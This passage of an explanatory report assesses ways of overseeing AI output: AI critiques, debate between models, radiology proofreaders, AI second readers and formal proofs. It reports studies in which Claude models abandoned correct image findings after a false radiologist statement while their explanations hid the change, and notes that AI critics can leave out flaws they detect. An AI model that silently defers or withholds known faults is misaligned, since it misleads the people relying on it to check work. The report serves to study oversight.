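This arrangement doesn't correct the AI's confident mistakes. Based on the published accuracy figures, the AI got about 125 of the other 1,638 sentences wrong, and no person checked any of those 1,638. The best system in the table made about 170 errors, so nearly three quarters of them were confident AI mistakes. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

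Google DeepMind warned in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that raters who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. Jain and colleagues later compared nine ways of showing people the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. When the AI was right, people who saw its reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help.

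Overall accuracy improved only when people saw the AI's search results and selected quotations without its reasoning or verdict. With this help, they were right 79.3% of the time when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The benefit did not last. In a later round, after many raters had practised, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% across all sentences. On the uncertain sentences, the quotations no longer made a clear difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than having no help. Practice may also explain part of the gain in the last row of the table, because that experiment was open to people who had taken part before.

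### Debate between models

In a debate, each AI has a reason to point out what the other leaves out, so the judge should hear the best case against a wrong answer. In a trial of debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries, people answered correctly 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They were still wrong more than two fifths of the time. On related subtopics, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a rise that could easily be due to chance.

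AI judges may sometimes do better than people. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a trial on claims about COVID-19 in which human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. In the 2026 trial, however, weaker AI judges did not benefit comparably from debate in most settings, and some became less accurate.

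Recchia and colleagues tested a simpler version in another experiment, with 192 people and hard questions about law, medicine and an invented language. Everyone made a first guess, talked to an AI and then gave a final answer. Half of them also read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. These people moved less toward the AI's preferred answer. On average, the odds they gave that answer rose about threefold, compared with fivefold for the others.

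Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the AI was wrong. But it weakened the AI's influence when it was right, so overall accuracy did not clearly improve (73% against 69%). The AI alone was right on 75% of the questions. The one-round debate that Jain and colleagues tested neither helped nor misled people. The raters may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other form of help.

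Debate may also work less well as AI systems grow stronger, which is when people need it most. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but success rates fell in all four games as the system grew stronger.

### Is a critique another draft?

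A person who receives a critique has a finished list of faults to check, correct and approve. The list can include faults that don't exist (false additions) and leave out real ones (omissions). The contractors who worked with CriticGPT received its comments already filled in. They often kept or removed comments but less often added their own. Similarly, the radiologists in Singapore removed the AI's findings far more often than they added any.

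Saunders and colleagues' results show a similar sign. People with AI critiques listed about 50% more faults in total than people without them. But they took about as many faults from the AI as someone working alone listed in total, so they must have contributed only about half that number themselves. They may have searched less, or the AI may have already listed the faults they would have found. They edited only 15.3% of the AI critiques they used.

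Code reviewers who started from an AI review also kept mostly to the lines flagged in that review. Tufano and colleagues therefore suggest showing the AI's review only after the reviewer has submitted their own, as in the procedures where people judge first.

Even if a critique makes people search less, it can still help them find more errors overall. Let f be the share of errors that the critic flags, g the share of these that the person accepts as real, and h the share of unflagged errors that the person finds anyway. Then:

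detection rate = f × g + (1 − f) × h

Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 40% of errors. With an AI critic, the reviewer accepts 90% of its correct flags but finds only 20% of the errors it misses. If the critic flags 60% of the errors, the reviewer catches 62% in total. If it flags only 20%, the reviewer catches 34%, less than the 40% they would find alone.

An AI critic may leave a fault out of its critique even when it can detect that the answer is flawed. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at recognising flawed answers than at explaining the flaws, so the lack of a criticism was weak evidence that an answer was sound.

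Giving several people the same critique may make their opinions less independent. In a very small test reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a scientific paper based on the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The four may have agreed because the critique anchored them or because they all had the same information. Either way, counting their scores as four separate opinions would overstate how much they support one another.

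Adding more AI critics may not restore that independence. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study of 82 scientific papers in which AI reviews overlapped with one another much more than human reviews did. GPT-5.2's reviews scored higher than the best human reviews for criticisms that were correct, important and well supported (60.0% against 48.2%), but its individual criticisms were correct less often.

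### Language models that proofread reports

Hospitals could similarly use a language model to check whether a radiology report contradicts itself, for example by describing a fracture in the left hand and then diagnosing one in the right. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026), the model DeepSeek-R1 found 84.4% of 64 planted errors after seeing a few examples. Two groups of trainees found about half, and more senior groups found between 69% and 94%.

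In tests with planted errors, a large share of the reports contain one. Errors are rarer in real reports, so a larger share of the flags are false alarms. Suppose 1% of 1,000 reports contain an error and an AI proofreader wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones. It will raise 99 false alarms for at most 10 real errors. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (2026) tested a simple AI proofreader on 1,000 real reports that doctors had not marked as erroneous. The proofreader flagged about 190 reports, and only 12 of those contained a true error.

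The researchers then had the AI extract the relevant text first, look for errors, and re-examine each suspected error in a separate step. This version flagged 88 reports, 14 of which contained a true error. A radiologist who spent 30 seconds to two minutes on each flag would need about 45 minutes to three hours to find those 14. More than five in six flags were still false, and someone who has just dismissed several false alarms in a row may dismiss a true one.

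DeepSeek-R1 did better on 800 real emergency reports, where 56.5% of its flags were true errors. That study also counted spelling and punctuation mistakes, which are more common and matter less to patients.

Requiring two models to agree is another way to reduce false alarms. RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports* describes a study in which two models flagged 606 of 55,339 chest X-ray reports. Two radiologists checked 200 of these. Both confirmed the error in 99, and only one did in another 64, so the accuracy of the flags depends heavily on which radiologist's standard the hospital adopts.

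None of these proofreaders looked at the images. They would have had nothing to flag in the example at the start of this report, where the AI left out a pneumothorax but every sentence it wrote was true.

### An AI second reader after sign-off

The AI has to read the X-ray itself to find that pneumothorax. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) tested software that reads X-rays after the radiologist has signed the report, in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*. One program looks for abnormalities in the image and another extracts the findings from the report. The system flags the case if the image seems to show something important that the report lacks.

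The researchers ran it on 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals.

| Stage | X-rays |
|---|---|
| Checked by the AI | 25,104 |
| Flagged as a possible miss | 5,289 (21.1%) |
| Judged relevant by the vendor's radiologist | 47 |
| Confirmed by the hospital's radiologist | 35 (0.1% of all X-rays) |

The 35 misses were 25 lung nodules, six pneumothoraces and four consolidations (areas where something other than air fills the lung). The vendor's radiologist reviewed all the flags in under five hours, or less than nine minutes per confirmed miss. The original radiologist could not have relied on the AI's findings, because the AI ran only after they had finished.

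But the review of the flags has the same weakness as other searches for rare targets. Only about one flag in 150 was confirmed as a miss, and the vendor's radiologist averaged three seconds on each flag. Nobody independently checked the 5,242 flags that the radiologist dismissed, or the 19,815 X-rays that the AI did not flag. The true rate of relevant misses could therefore be well above 0.1%.

### AI checkers can be misled too

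An AI that reads the signed report before it looks at the X-ray might repeat the radiologist's mistake. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) tested something close to this in August, in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*. Four of Anthropic's Claude models answered yes-or-no questions about 20 medical images. The researchers then gave the models a false finding, either as output from a software tool the model could use or as a sentence attributed to a radiologist, and asked again.

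The strongest model, Claude Opus 5, had answered 13 of the eligible questions correctly. It abandoned 10 of those answers when the false finding came from the supposed radiologist, but only one when it came from the tool. The other three models abandoned between 86% and 89% of their correct answers after the radiologist's statement.

The models may have deferred to human authority, but the two conditions also differed in how the models received the information. The radiologist's statement appeared directly in the conversation, whereas a model saw the tool's finding only if it chose to use the tool. With only 13 to 18 questions per model, the exact rates are also uncertain.

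The models' explanations gave almost no sign of the change. In one case, Claude Opus 5 described the normal curve of the diaphragm, but after reading the false statement, it reported that the curve was missing and presented this as something visible in the image. A person who read only the final explanation would think the AI had independently confirmed the radiologist's finding.

RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* describes a larger test in which Dietrich and colleagues gave ten models 400 exam questions. They added either a prominent but misleading fact, to create anchoring, or a confident statement that sounded like an expert's.

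| Added to the question | Text questions correct | Image questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Misleading fact | 80.4% | 19.9% |
| Confident expert-like statement | 63.7% | 14.6% |

Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would get 25% right. With either addition, the models scored below 25% on image questions, which suggests they were following the misleading text instead of the image. Telling the models to look for misleading cues, or showing them an example of one, recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

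A hospital can reduce this risk by having the AI read the image before it receives the report. Topff and colleagues tested a system that analyses the image and the report separately, so a confidently worded sentence in the report cannot change what the system detects in the image.

### Rules, tests and proofs

Some checks do not depend on how convincing a draft is. For example, a simple rule can reject a statement if the report it cites belongs to a different examination. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested such rules on six AI agents that wrote entries in simulated patient records. The share of attempts containing a serious error was 19.4% without the rules, 16.7% with 11 rules, and 13.2% with the rules and an AI checker. The drop from the rules alone could be due to chance. About two thirds of the actions these safeguards blocked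 would have done no harm.

Programmers can go further by running the code. A test that calls the file function with "/safedir-private/passwords" will fail if the function opens the file, even if nobody has noticed the faulty line. But a test covers only the inputs that someone thought to try, and a programmer who did not think of folders with similar names would probably not write this one.

A mathematical proof can cover every input of a given kind. The programmer states a property that the code should have, and someone writes a proof that it always holds. A small program called a proof checker then confirms that each step follows from the ones before. If an AI wrote the proof, nobody has to trust the AI or read its argument, because the proof checker rejects any invalid step.

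For most software, writing such proofs by hand takes too much expert work. Proving the core of the operating system seL4 correct took about 20 person-years. An AI that writes proofs could greatly reduce this work. Trying to prove code correct can also expose bugs, because nobody can prove a property that the code does not have.

A person must still check that the AI proved the right property. For example, an AI might prove that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The program could still calculate the wrong answer, or crash on larger inputs.

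A correct proof can still leave the file function unsafe. Suppose the stated property is that the function opens only files whose address begins with "/safedir". An AI could prove this for ChatGPT's faulty code, and the proof checker would accept the proof, but the function would still open the password file. The property is much shorter than most programs, so a person has less to read. But if an AI drafted the property, the person has to notice that a condition is missing from a sensible-looking sentence.
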